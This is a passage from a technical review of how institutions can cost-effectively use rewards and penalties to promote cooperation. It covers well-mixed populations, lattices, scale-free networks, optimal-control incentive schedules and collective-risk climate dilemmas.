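All three schemes also make the simplifying assumption that the first mutant is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. But if the population cooperates 99% of the time, 99% of the mutants will be defectors. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* gives the correct weights, the long-run frequencies of the two uniform states, and Duong and colleagues use them in the 2025 paper. With these weights, the mixed-state cost of rewards in the three-player example is 26.9 at θ₀ and 21.5 at θ₂, so the saving from the larger reward rises from 3% to 20%. This correction works in the opposite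 direction to the missing payments, but it is far too small to offset them for an institution that rewards full cooperation.

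## Paying only when and where cooperators need it

Uniform rewards cost most when nearly everyone already cooperates, so an institution could save money by stopping earlier. In *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation*, Han and Tran-Thanh (2018) study a rule under which the institution pays θ to every cooperator in any round with at most t cooperators, and pays nothing in rounds with more. Setting t to N − 1 gives the uniform reward of the previous section, which is paid until no defectors remain.

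### The condition on t × θ

With up to t cooperators, an increase in their number is e^(β(θ − d)) times as likely as a decrease, as before. With more than t, the institution no longer offsets the payoff gap, and the ratio is e^(−βd). Multiplying the ratios over all N − 1 mixed states gives

ρ_C/ρ_D = e^(β(tθ − (N − 1)d)),

so a target of ω requires

tθ ≥ (N − 1)d + ln(ω/(1 − ω))/β.

The right-hand side does not depend on the scheme. Han and Tran-Thanh use the example of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, 100 players and β = 0.1. The first term is 101, and the second is 46 for 99% cooperation, so t × θ must be at least 147. With θ = 5, t must be at least 30, and with θ = 40 it must be at least 4. With θ = 1, t × θ is at most 99, below the 101 needed for even 50% cooperation.

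The institution could also vary the reward with the number of cooperators. The rewards per cooperator, summed over every number of cooperators from 1 to 99, would then have to total at least 147. Many schedules meet this condition, and their costs differ enormously.

### When to stop

The smallest t that meets the target is usually a very expensive choice, although it looks like the cheapest. The table gives the expected total cost until everyone behaves alike, calculated as in the previous section, for the same example with θ = 5. All the schemes shown meet the 99% target.

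| Pay while cooperators number at most | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.6 million | over 10³³ |
| 80 | 222,000 | 860 billion |
| 92 | 173,000 | 10.4 million |
| 98 | 207,000 | 177,000 |
| 99 (always) | 239,000 | 157,000 |

With t = 30, the reward pushes cooperation up whenever there are 30 cooperators or fewer, and the payoff gap pushes it down whenever there are more, so the population stays near 30 cooperators. At β = 0.1, one behaviour takes about 270,000 rounds on average to take over, compared with about 900 if the institution always pays, and the institution's total cost keeps growing in the meantime. The 99% is also misleading here, because it counts only time spent in uniform states. Unless mutants appear much less often than once in 270,000 rounds, the population will spend most of its time with a minority of cooperators.

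Stopping late avoids this trap and saves the most expensive payments. A visit to the state with 99 cooperators lasts 101 rounds on average and costs 50,000, nine times as much as a visit to the state with 91. Under weak selection, the institution can rely on chance to remove the last few defectors. At β = 0.1, a population with 92 cooperators and no rewards has a 7% chance of losing its last eight defectors before it falls back to 91 cooperators, where a scheme with t = 91 would resume paying. At β = 1 the chance is about 1 in 5,500, so the population keeps falling back and the institution keeps paying. Even stopping at 98 instead of 99 raises the cost by 13%.

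Han and Tran-Thanh found the same pattern. The cheapest t was below N − 1 for β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and equal to N − 1 for β = 1. The range of t that costs less than always paying is wider when selection is weaker. In the example with θ = 5 and β = 0.1, it runs from 79 to 98. They explain that the cost is lowest near 90% because cooperators can then maintain their numbers without help. But selection still favours defectors at that level. Stopping payments there saves money because cooperators are close enough to full cooperation that they sometimes reach it by chance.

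The saving from stopping early is smaller if the institution can also choose the reward θ. The smallest reward that meets the 99% target is about 1.48, and always paying it costs 77,000. The cheapest combination, a t of about 95 and a reward of 1.55, costs 64,000. Cutting the reward from 5 to 1.48 saves far more than stopping early, but the smaller reward leaves less room for error in estimating the payoff gap.

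The proofs in the previous section cover an institution that always pays, t = N − 1. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* studies the opposite extreme, t = 1, where the institution rewards only a lone cooperator. It proves that the total cost then rises with θ at every selection intensity, so the smallest sufficient reward costs least. This holds both when the first mutant is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector and when it is always a cooperator among defectors. But the sufficient reward is huge, 147 in the example above. The paper also shows that if the reward exceeds the payoff gap, as it must for any majority target, the cost grows without limit as selection becomes stronger. This is because the payment reliably produces a second cooperator, the institution then stops paying, and the population reliably falls back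 to one cooperator.

For values of t in between, the paper relies on computation. In populations of three and four, the cost curve dipped only when t was N − 1. Where there is a dip, a larger reward can cost less in total. Duong, Durbac and Han conjecture that in every population a critical value of t separates cost curves with a dip from those without one, but they have not proved it.

### Paying at the border

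In all these models, anyone may meet anyone, so the institution can only decide when to pay. If people deal mainly with their neighbours, it can also decide where. Han, Lynch and colleagues placed 10,000 agents on a 100 by 100 grid in *Fostering Cooperation in Structured Populations Through Local and Global Interference Strategies* (2018). Each agent plays with its four neighbours. It earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour if it cooperates and 1.8 if it defects, and nothing from defecting neighbours. Everyone then copies the neighbour with the highest total earnings.

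They compared two kinds of rule. A global rule rewards all cooperators whenever their share of the population is at or below a threshold. A local rule rewards a cooperator only if at most a certain number of its neighbours cooperate.

The global rule worked only with a threshold above about 85%. With lower thresholds, the rewards raised cooperation past the threshold and then stopped, cooperation fell, and the rewards started again. This matches the right-hand column of the table above, because copying the highest-payoff neighbour without error amounts to very strong selection.

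The local rule led to full cooperation if it rewarded every cooperator who had at least one defecting neighbour. If it rewarded only those who had two or more, cooperation settled at a partial level and the institution had to keep paying rewards in every round.

Paying only the cooperators who border defectors is cheap because a block's border grows much more slowly than its area. A square block of 50 by 50 cooperators contains 2,500 agents, but only 196 of them are on its edge. As blocks grow and merge, the number of recipients falls to zero, whereas it keeps rising until no defectors are left if every cooperator is paid. In a simulation with imperfect imitation and a reward of 3, both rules reached full cooperation, but paying at the border cost 220,000 in total and paying every cooperator cost 2.1 million.

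However, the local rule needs a larger reward when agents copy without error. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4 × 1.8 = 7.2. Each cooperator next to it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 + θ, so the defector switches if θ exceeds 4.2. A reward above 4.2 is enough if the institution pays every cooperator.

Under the local rule, two defectors that touch at a corner can persist. They share two cooperating neighbours, each of which earns only 2 + θ. If θ is below 5.2, these two neighbours copy the defectors while the defectors copy their other neighbours, so the pair changes places every round. The two neighbours could copy cooperators further inside if the rule paid those cooperators, but without payment they earn only 4. For rewards between 4.2 and 5.2, paying everyone is therefore cheaper. Imperfect imitation breaks up such cycles, which is why a reward of 3 was enough in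 the simulation above, though the population took longer to reach full cooperation.

An institution that knew everyone's earnings could pay each cooperator just enough to out-earn its best-paid defecting neighbour. Han and colleagues found this only slightly cheaper than the fixed border payment, though it requires much more information.

The institution may also distinguish between kinds of cooperators. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let some cooperators pay to punish defectors and others pay to reward cooperators. Institutional rewards for these two groups substantially raised cooperation, while rewards for those who only cooperated had little effect. One likely reason is that subsidies for punishers offset the cost of punishing, which otherwise makes it attractive to cooperate but leave punishment to others (second-order free-riding).

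### Networks with a few highly connected agents

On a grid, everyone has four neighbours, but in many real networks most people have few links and a few people have very many. Cimpeanu, Han and Santos (2019), in *Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks*, repeated the experiment on networks of this kind with 5,000 agents, the same payoffs and an average of four links each. They used networks with low clustering, where an agent's neighbours are seldom linked to each other, and networks with high clustering, where they often are.

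In networks with low clustering, rewards could reduce cooperation. Cooperation in these networks is high without intervention, because a well-connected cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns a lot and others copy it. When the institution paid 5 to every cooperator as long as no more than 80% of agents cooperated, the population could enter a cycle in which average cooperation was lower than with no payments. Very small rewards did less harm, so over part of the range, increasing the reward reduced cooperation. In well-mixed populations and on grids, increasing the reward per cooperator never reduced cooperation.

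The damage occurs when the reward is large enough to keep some cooperators going among defectors but too small to convert the defectors. Suppose a defector has 50 neighbours and earns 18 because ten of them cooperate. A cooperator with two links earns at most 7, even with a reward of 5, so the defector has no reason to change, and agents around it copy it. If only one of the ten still cooperated, the defector would earn 1.8, and that last cooperator would earn more with just two cooperating partners of its own. By keeping the cooperators going, the institution also keeps up the payoff of the defector that exploits them. Defection can also spread from such clusters to larger groups of cooperators that defectors could not otherwise have held.

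The size of this effect depends partly on when one measures it. Cimpeanu and colleagues stopped after 75 rounds and averaged the last 25, but they note that many of the cycles end in full cooperation after about 250 rounds. They still treat such schemes as failures, because by then the institution may have paid as much as 20,000 in each round of payments. To do better than no payments, the institution had to keep paying until more than 90% cooperated. Very small rewards then gave small gains, and larger gains required extremely high rewards.

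Cooperation is much easier to sustain in highly clustered networks. Without rewards, it still often collapses if the oldest and best-connected agents start as defectors. But a minimal reward to all remaining cooperators, at any point in the decline, was enough to bring the population to full cooperation. Paying while more than half the population cooperated added to the cost with little benefit.

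Paying only the well-connected cooperators, whom others copy, worked at low rewards when clustering was high. The institution had to pay cooperators with at least about 60% as many links as the best-connected agent. Larger payments could again favour defection, because they kept cooperators alive next to well-connected defectors, who used the extra earnings to convert the remaining well-connected cooperators. With low clustering the rule achieved little, because the surviving defectors were among poorly connected agents whom the payments did not reach. In a public goods game on a similar network, *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* (2014) finds that giving more to well-connected agents is best when the multiplier is large.

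In 2019, Cimpeanu and colleagues expected random errors in imitation to reduce the cycles. The follow-up, *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, 2023), found the opposite. With 2,000 agents, imperfect imitation and 500 rounds, insufficient rewards also lowered cooperation in highly clustered networks. The local rule was the most likely to lower cooperation, but it was also the cheapest way to reach nearly complete cooperation when its threshold and reward were right. For any level of cooperation, the cheapest scheme cost at most a tenth as much in highly clustered networks as in the others.

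The two papers disagree about whether paying only well-connected agents can lower cooperation. The later one reports that it never did when agents copied without error. The earlier one found that it could in networks with low clustering, if the cutoff was low and the rewards were small or moderate.

Both papers recommend combining the local rule with a cutoff, so that only cooperators with at least 5% as many links as the best-connected agent qualify. The combination nearly eliminated the harmful cycles and reduced spending. The 2023 paper describes the cutoff as leaving out the bottom 5% of agents, but it probably leaves out far more. In a low-clustering network of 5,000 agents, the best-connected agent typically has well over 100 links and about half of all agents have two, so the cutoff would exclude roughly nine agents in ten.

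### What the institution has to know

| Scheme | What the institution must observe | What it must know to set the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay every cooperator | Who cooperates | Payoff gap and selection intensity |
| Stop above t cooperators | Also how many cooperate in each round | The same, with selection intensity also deciding t |
| Pay cooperators next to a defector | Also who deals with whom, and what each neighbour does | Gain from exploiting a cooperator |
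| Match the best-paid neighbour | Also what each neighbour earns | Nothing further |
| Pay well-connected cooperators | Who cooperates and how many links each has | How clustered the network is |

Each of these models assumes that the information is free and correct. Duong and colleagues, for instance, assume that the number of cooperators is known in every round. Cimpeanu and colleagues leave the cost of gathering information out of their comparisons, but they note that the number of links may cost nothing to observe, as on a social network, while the local rule requires a survey of every neighbourhood.

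The institution needs a more accurate count of cooperators when selection is stronger. In the example with 100 players and θ = 5, an institution that stops paying anywhere between 86 and 96 cooperators spends at most 7% more than the minimum when β is 0.1. When β is 1, stopping at 95 costs more than five times as much as stopping at 99.

The agents in these models also do not know the payment rule. Cimpeanu and colleagues note that real people might notice a scheme and change their behaviour to qualify for it. The border rule would give them a reason to. On the grid with a reward of 5.2, a cooperator with one defecting neighbour earns 8.2. If that neighbour starts to cooperate, the payment stops and the cooperator earns 4.

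## Budgets that change over time and the cost of holding the target

The schemes so far fix the size of the incentive and vary who receives it or when payment stops. An institution could also change the size as cooperation spreads, for example by paying generously at first and less later. Finding the best schedule is an optimal control problem, like using knowledge of how a rocket responds to thrust to choose the thrust at each moment that gets it into orbit on the least fuel. Here the share of cooperators x replaces the rocket's position, and the incentive θ replaces the thrust.

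Wang and colleagues applied the method to the public goods game in 2019, and *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended it to networks. In both papers, the institution must raise the share of cooperators, x, from x₀ to 1 − ε at the lowest cumulative cost, with no time limit. Here ε is the tolerated share of defectors. The 2023 paper sets the cost per unit of time at half the square of the spending. Scaled to one agent, that is ½(xθ)² for rewards and ½((1 − x)θ)² for penalties.

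### Why the best incentive is constant

The standard tool is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which works with the lowest cost of finishing the job from each point. Call this V(x). Because there is no deadline, V depends on x and not on the date. Along the best path, whatever the institution spends in a moment must reduce the remaining cost by the same amount. For rewards, this means

0 = min over θ of [½(xθ)² + V′(x) · x(1 − x)(θ − d)],

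where V′, the change in remaining cost as x rises, is negative. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives x²θ = −V′(x) · x(1 − x). Putting this back into the equation leaves ½x²θ² = x²θ(θ − d), so

θ = 2d.

The share x cancels out, and the same steps with 1 − x in the cost give 2d for penalties. The best incentive is therefore twice the payoff gap throughout.

A shorter argument leads to the same answer. Dividing the cost per unit of time by the speed at which cooperation grows gives the cost of each small step forward:

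½ · x/(1 − x) · θ²/(θ − d).

Only the last factor depends on θ. With d = 1, it is 4.5 at θ = 1.5, 4 at θ = 2 and 4.5 at θ = 3. An incentive smaller than 2d must be paid for longer because it barely offsets the defector's advantage, while a larger one raises the squared cost. At 2d, half the incentive cancels the defector's advantage and the other half makes cooperation spread exactly as fast as it would have declined with no incentive.

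On networks, the best incentive is still twice the minimum needed, but that minimum depends on how agents imitate. The 2023 paper assumes that every agent has k neighbours and that selection is weak. With b = 2, c = 1 and k = 4, the minimum per interaction is 0.5 if neighbours compete to replace an agent who dies, and 0.67 if an agent chooses between its own behaviour and its neighbours' in proportion to payoff. It is 1 under the other two rules, one of which is pairwise comparison. The best incentives are therefore 1, 1.33 and 2, respectively. In simulations on random, small-world and scale-free networks, these incentives also cost less than the alternatives tried.

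Wang and colleagues see two practical advantages. The institution does not need to track the level of cooperation to set the incentive, and under the first two rules the incentive can be small enough that the agents still face a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second advantage requires an incentive below the cost of cooperating, but the incentives in the paper's example are 1, which equals that cost, and 1.33, which exceeds it.

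### What it costs to reach the target

Adding up the steps from x₀ to 1 − ε at θ = 2d gives the establishment cost. For rewards it is

2d[ln((1 − x₀)/ε) − (1 − ε − x₀)],

and for penalties it is

2d[ln((1 − ε)/x₀) − (1 − ε − x₀)].

The totals differ only in the logarithm. As before, rewards cost most near the end and penalties near the start, so the reward total depends mostly on ε and the penalty total on x₀. Penalties are cheaper if x₀ is larger than ε, and rewards are cheaper if x₀ is smaller.

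*Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games* (Wang, Cao and Chen, 2023) also lets the institution split the incentive θ. A cooperator receives a fixed share p of θ and a defector loses the rest. The best total incentive is again 2d for any p. The table gives the costs for d = 1 and a target of 99%.

| Starting share of cooperators | Rewards only | Penalties only | Best fixed split | Rewards below 50%, penalties above |
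|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 (16% as rewards) | 0.76 |
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 11.8 | 5.4 (65% as rewards) | 0.77 |

Wang, Cao and Chen's printed formula for the best split has the wrong numerator, and in the first row it would put 112% of the incentive into rewards. The step before it is correct and gives the 16%. A fixed split helps because it spreads the cost more evenly over time. The earlier switching rule at equal efficiencies, shown in the last column, does far better, although cooperation spreads no faster.

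In the 2019 paper, the targets in each group share a budget, so the institution controls the budget per player. The best budget changes over time only to keep the average incentive at 2d. In the five-player example from the first section, d is 0.4, so the incentive stays at 0.8. As cooperation rises from 50% to 99%, the reward budget rises from 0.41 to 0.79 per player, while the penalty budget falls from 0.41 to 0.16. The total cost per group is about 68.6 for rewards and 7.8 for penalties. For both, the best budget costs less than either a constant budget of 0.5 or one that shrinks in proportion to the remaining defectors, though it is not the fastest.

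That cost term includes money the institution sets aside and never uses. When 99% cooperate, about 95% of groups of five contain nobody to punish, but the formula still includes their full budgets. Counting only the fines imposed would halve the cost of penalties to about 3.9 but barely change the cost of rewards, since almost every group contains a cooperator.

### What depends on the squared cost

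Squaring the spending means that an institution which spends twice as fast incurs four times the cost. This is plausible if money is hard to raise quickly, but the totals above are then not amounts of money. The money spent per unit of time is simply xθ or (1 − x)θ, and over the whole path it adds up to

θ/(θ − d) · ln((1 − x₀)/ε) for rewards and θ/(θ − d) · ln((1 − ε)/x₀) for penalties.

The factor θ/(θ − d) falls towards 1 as θ grows, so the institution spends less in total when it pays more per target. The table compares the two measures for a constant incentive, with d = 1, x₀ = 10% and a target of 99%.

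| Incentive θ | Rewards, squared cost | Rewards, money | Penalties, squared cost | Penalties, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 13.5 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 20.1 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 2.5 |

The result θ = 2d depends on defining cost as the square of the money spent. If cost is proportional to spending, the best policy is the strongest incentive allowed. If cost is spending to the power m, the same calculation gives θ = md/(m − 1), which is 3d for m = 1.5 and 1.5d for m = 3, and grows without limit as m approaches 1. The comparison of rewards with penalties depends less on how cost is defined, because penalties are cheaper under both the proportional and squared measures when x₀ is larger than ε.

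The case for an unlimited incentive also depends on the replicator equation, in which doubling the advantage θ − d doubles the speed of change. Under the Fermi rule, the speed is limited because the probability of copying cannot exceed one. In the large-population version that Traulsen and colleagues derived, the money spent is proportional to θ/tanh(β(θ − d)/2), where β is the selection intensity. This is lowest at a finite θ even though the cost is linear. For d = 1, the minimum is at θ = 9.3 when β is 0.1, at 2.7 when β is 1 and at 1.3 when β is 10. An institution that knows little about selection intensity therefore has no more reason to choose 2d than a larger or smaller multiple.

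### Upkeep after the target

All these optimization problems end when cooperation reaches 1 − ε. If the institution stopped paying at that point, cooperation would fall from 99% to 50% in 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation with d = 1, less than the 6.8 units it took to rise from 10% to 99% at θ = 2. Paying the establishment cost achieves very little unless the institution then pays an upkeep cost.

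The control papers above do not calculate that cost, but elementary algebra is enough to estimate it. Suppose each agent switches behaviour at random at a rate μ per unit of time. When the share of defectors, y, is small, random switches add about μ to it and imitation removes (θ − d)y. The two balance when

y = μ/(θ − d).

Penalties then cost θy, or μθ/(θ − d), per agent per unit of time. Rewards go to everyone else and cost about θ. The table uses d = 1 and μ = 0.001.

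| Incentive θ | Share of defectors | Upkeep with penalties | Upkeep with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1% | 0.011 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.025% | 0.00125 | 5.00 |

As in the finite population, a larger penalty lowers the cost of holding the target, though never below μ, and a larger reward raises it almost one for one. An institution that rewards should therefore pay the smallest reward that holds the target, about d + μ/ε, or 1.1 for a target of 99%. Under the squared cost, it should pay a constant reward of 2 until cooperation reaches the target, then a constant 1.1.

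If the institution uses rewards, maintaining cooperation soon costs more than establishing it. Raising cooperation from 10% to 99% with a reward of 2 costs about 9 units of money per agent, and holding it at 99% with a reward of 1.1 costs the same amount within 8.3 units of time. With a penalty of 2, raising cooperation costs 4.6 units per agent, and maintaining it takes about 2,300 units of time to cost as much. These figures ignore mutation while cooperation is rising, which would change them by only a few per cent.

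Mutation also determines how many cooperators a population of defectors starts with. The 2023 paper on networks omits mutation and assumes that some cooperators are present from the beginning. Without an incentive, random switching would keep about μ/d of the population cooperating, or 0.1% here. Raising cooperation from there to 99% costs about 9.2 units of money with rewards and 13.8 with penalties, both at θ = 2. But the cost of holding 99% with rewards cancels that saving in a little over four units of time. An institution that intends to hold the target for longer should use penalties throughout, or begin with rewards and switch to penalties once it reaches the target.

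*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium (2023)* studies a mediator who pays learning players to reach a chosen outcome. The players' average payoff ends up nearly as good as that of the best single action in hindsight. The mediator cannot guarantee the outcome with a finite total budget. It can if total payments may grow without limit, and the average payment per round can still shrink towards zero. The chosen outcome is an equilibrium, so nobody gains by leaving it once the others are playing it. Full cooperation in the donation game is not an equilibrium, so a reward scheme must keep paying at least d to sustain it. Only the penalty scheme resembles the vanishing payments, because it seldom has to impose its fines. In *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players (2025)*, where the mediator can also send players signals, successful steering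 requires constant payments in every game considered.

### When the incentive should change on the way

The constant incentive relies on having unlimited time. Both Wang papers on institutional reward and punishment, from 2019 and 2023, leave the speed of the transition to later work, and the 2023 paper suggests that a varying schedule might suit cases where speed matters. The method above can handle a deadline, because a deadline has the same effect as a fixed charge for each unit of time. With λ as twice that charge, the best reward becomes

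θ = d + √(d² + λ/x²),

and the best penalty has 1 − x in place of x. The institution raises λ until the path is fast enough. Without a deadline λ is zero and θ returns to 2d.

Suppose the institution has only 3.5 units of time to raise cooperation from 10% to 99%, about half the time it would otherwise take. The best reward starts at 11.0, falls to 3.2 when half the population cooperates and ends at 2.4. The best penalty starts at 2.1, is 2.2 at the halfway point and ends at about 36. Both incentives are strongest when they have the fewest targets, because extra speed costs least then.

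| Squared cost, d = 1 | No deadline | Deadline, constant incentive of 2.9 | Deadline, best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Penalties | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

The varying schedule saves about 4% for rewards and 9% for penalties compared with a constant incentive that meets the same deadline. With penalties, the institution can halve the time for only about 1% more, provided it can impose a fine of 36. A varying schedule is worth using under a deadline, but choosing penalties over rewards matters much more.

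A spending limit also changes the schedule. If the institution can spend at most 1.5 per agent and unit of time, it can afford a reward of 2 until 75% cooperate, and then has to lower it to about 1.5. The limit restricts penalties when cooperation is low. Starting from 10% cooperation, the fine can be only 1.67, and it reaches 2 once a quarter of the population cooperates. The institution should use 2d whenever it can afford it and otherwise spend up to the limit. With a limit below 0.9, penalties could not raise cooperation from 10%, and with a limit below 0.99, rewards could not raise it to 99%. Sasaki and colleagues found the same pattern for fixed budgets.

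Even without deadlines or limits, the incentive should change as the payoff gap between defectors and cooperators changes. In *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks*, Aurachman and Punzo (2026) solve the problem for any Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming the incentive costs half its square, however many agents receive it. The optimal incentive is twice the current gap. For example, if a player gains 2 by defecting against a defector and 1 by defecting against a cooperator, the gap is 2 − x, where x is the fraction of cooperators, so the incentive should fall from nearly 4 towards 2 as cooperation spreads.

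They also place agents on a network and let them cooperate to any degree from none to full. The best incentive then differs from agent to agent, and they report that one agent may receive a reward while another receives a punishment. This last claim is doubtful because they define the control as the reward for cooperating minus the (negative) punishment for defecting, so rewards and punishments both make it positive. They read a negative value as punishment, but it would make defecting more attractive to that agent.

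The gap can also vary because players misjudge each other's payoffs, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors*. Suppose b = 2 and c = 1, with half the incentive paid as rewards and half as penalties. If cooperators see half of what defectors earn, while defectors see 90% of what cooperators earn, the best incentive falls from 2.2 when cooperation is rare to 1.3 when it is nearly universal. When both sides make the same proportional error, the best incentive stays at 2c, but the cost changes. It rises by a third if everyone sees half the true payoffs, because players react less to differences, and falls by a fifth if everyone sees one and a half times the true payoffs. Wang and colleagues describe it as surprising that errors can lower the cost of cooperation.

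Their formula for unequal errors makes the errors proportional to payoffs, so adding the same sum to everybody's payoff changes the recommended incentive, although it has no effect in the basic model. An institution would therefore have to know the level of payoffs as well as the gap.

In some problems the best incentive switches between extremes. In *Optimal control policies for evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, Paarporn, Eksin and colleagues (2018) studied a population whose members share a resource that cooperators restore and defectors deplete. When the resource is plentiful, defection always gives a higher payoff. When it is scarce, an outside authority can raise or lower the payoff for mutual cooperation by up to 1. The authority wants as much of the resource as possible over 100 units of time, regardless of what it spends. The researchers prove that the best incentive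 is then always at one of its two limits, which control engineers call a bang-bang policy.

In a case where the resource would have settled at an intermediate level without intervention, the computed policy discouraged cooperation as hard as it could near each peak of the resource, then quickly reversed, and the resource swung between high and low levels. Two starting guesses for the computation produced policies that scored 25.6 and 30.0, so the search finds locally good policies and may miss the best one. In sample runs for the four kinds of game where the resource collapses by itself, the computed policies did not prevent the collapse. The swings occur partly because the authority scores success by adding up the square of the resource. Under that rule, a resource that spends half its time at 0.9 and half at 0.1 scores 0.41 on average, while one that stays at 0.5 scores 0.25.

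## Collective-risk dilemmas with a threshold

The payoff gap also changes with the level of cooperation when a group has to prevent a loss instead of producing a gain. In a collective-risk dilemma, each of n players starts with an endowment B and can contribute a fraction c of it. If at least m players contribute, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, everyone loses it with probability p. Researchers use the game to model climate policy because a missed target endangers countries whether or not they cut emissions.

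### The decisive contributor

A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly m − 1 of the other n − 1 members contribute. With fewer, the group misses the threshold anyway, and with more, it succeeds anyway. A decisive contributor removes a probability p of losing B, which is worth pB on average. In a large population with a share x of cooperators, cooperators therefore earn more than defectors by

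pB · C(n − 1, m − 1) · x^(m − 1) · (1 − x)^(n − m) − cB,

where C(n − 1, m − 1) is the number of ways to choose m − 1 contributors from the other n − 1 members. This is the chance of being decisive times the expected saving, minus the contribution.

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, derive this formula and apply it to groups of six with a threshold of three and a contribution of 10%. The chance of being decisive is then 10x²(1 − x)³, which peaks at 34.6% when 40% cooperate. Contributing can therefore increase a player's expected payoff only if 0.346p is more than 0.1, which requires a risk p above about 29%.

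| Risk p | Cooperation spreads if it starts above | Cooperation settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | never | 0% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 72% |

At a risk of 0.9, cooperation dies out if fewer than 13% cooperate, because most groups miss the threshold whatever one member does. Between 13% and 72%, cooperation spreads without institutional incentives. Above 72%, many groups have more contributors than they need, so defectors earn more and cooperation falls back.

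An institution can therefore either push the population past the lower point or hold it beyond the upper one. Pushing it past the lower point is a one-off expense. With B = 1 and a reward of 0.2, raising cooperation from 1% to 13% under the replicator equation costs about 0.19 per agent. Cooperation then rises to 72% without further payments, and about 95% of groups reach the threshold. Full cooperation would raise the average payoff only from 0.88 to 0.90 and would require continued rewards of 0.1 per agent per unit of time, which would add up to the one-off expense within two units of time.

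At a risk of 0.9, a smaller permanent incentive of 0.05 lowers the level of cooperation needed at the start to 8.5% and raises the final level to 79%. At a risk of 0.2, where cooperation cannot survive by itself, the same incentive lets cooperation spread from a starting level of 24% and settle at 58%.

The lower point depends on how much contributors can lose when their group fails. In Santos and Pacheco's payoffs, a contributor whose group suffers the disaster ends up cB behind a defector. If players can lose only what they have left, both end with nothing, so contributing to a group that misses the threshold costs much less. With that change, at a risk of 0.9, the lower point drops from 13% to about 4%, while the upper point hardly moves. The reward needed to start cooperation among defectors falls from 0.1 to just over 0.01.

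### Groups facing a loss in the laboratory

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) introduced the game as an experiment. Each member of a group of six received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. The group had to collect €120, an average of €20 each. If it fell short, the members lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment.

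| Chance of loss | Expected earnings if nobody contributes | Earnings if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups in the 10% condition could expect to earn more by ignoring the target, so their failure to reach it was not a failure of cooperation in the usual sense. Only the 90% condition creates a clear conflict between the group's interest and the temptation to hold back, and half the groups there failed even though success was worth five times as much. Ten groups per condition is also a small sample.

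Cooperation is difficult partly because players must trust each other to do their share. Suppose each player could give only €20 or nothing, so that all six had to give to reach the threshold. At a 90% risk, a player would gain by giving only if they thought each of the others was at least 64% likely to give. At a 50% or 10% risk, a player would never gain by giving. The actual players could adjust their contributions over ten rounds, which should have made coordination easier.

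The participants also knew exactly where the threshold was. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports experiments in which the fear of crossing a dangerous threshold made successful collective action almost certain, even when players did not know how large the damage would be. But cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

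Uncertainty about the threshold can undermine cooperation. Suppose the threshold in a group of six is equally likely to be any number from one to six. Whatever the others do, a player's contribution has a 1/6 chance of being decisive, so the advantage of cooperating is always pB/6 − cB. With a risk of 0.9, a contribution of 20% and B = 1, that is −0.05, and defecting always gives a higher expected payoff, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a known threshold of three, the same contribution would let cooperation spread once it exceeded 21% and settle at 61%. Uncertainty does not always hurt, though. With a contribution of 10%, the advantage under an unknown threshold is +0.05, so contributing always gives a higher expected payoff.

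A risk that falls by the same amount with each contributor gives the same constant advantage as an unknown threshold. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, analyse any risk that decreases with total contributions and find that the shape of the risk curve strongly affects whether cooperation is feasible. An institution would therefore need to know both how large the risk is and how it changes with contributions.

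### Getting past the lower point

Santos and Pacheco also simulate a finite population of 50, with a selection intensity of 5 and a mutation rate of 0.01. When the risk is high, the population spends most of its time with a majority of cooperators, wherever it starts. They conclude that random errors make the lower point irrelevant. If so, an institution would not be needed at high risk.

That conclusion depends on fairly weak selection. Payoffs in this game are fractions of an endowment of 1, so at β = 5 a player who earns 0.1 less than another copies them with a probability of only 0.62. Multiplying the step ratios over the seven states below the lower point shows that a climb past it is about 12 times less likely than a fall. At β = 50, it would be nearly 60 billion times less likely. Mutation helps the climb, but a population whose members reliably copy more successful players could remain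 stuck for a very long time.

In *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019) ask whether rewards or penalties better resolve the dilemma. They give each group a fixed budget, as in Chen and colleagues' model, and measure the average share of groups that reach their threshold. Their population has 50 players in groups of ten, with a contribution of 0.1 and a budget of 0.025 per player.

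As before, rewards from a fixed budget are strongest when cooperators are rare, and penalties are strongest when defectors are rare. A lone cooperator receives the group's whole budget of 0.25, which more than covers the contribution, so rewards can eliminate the lower point. Penalties barely move that barrier, but they can hold cooperation close to 100%.

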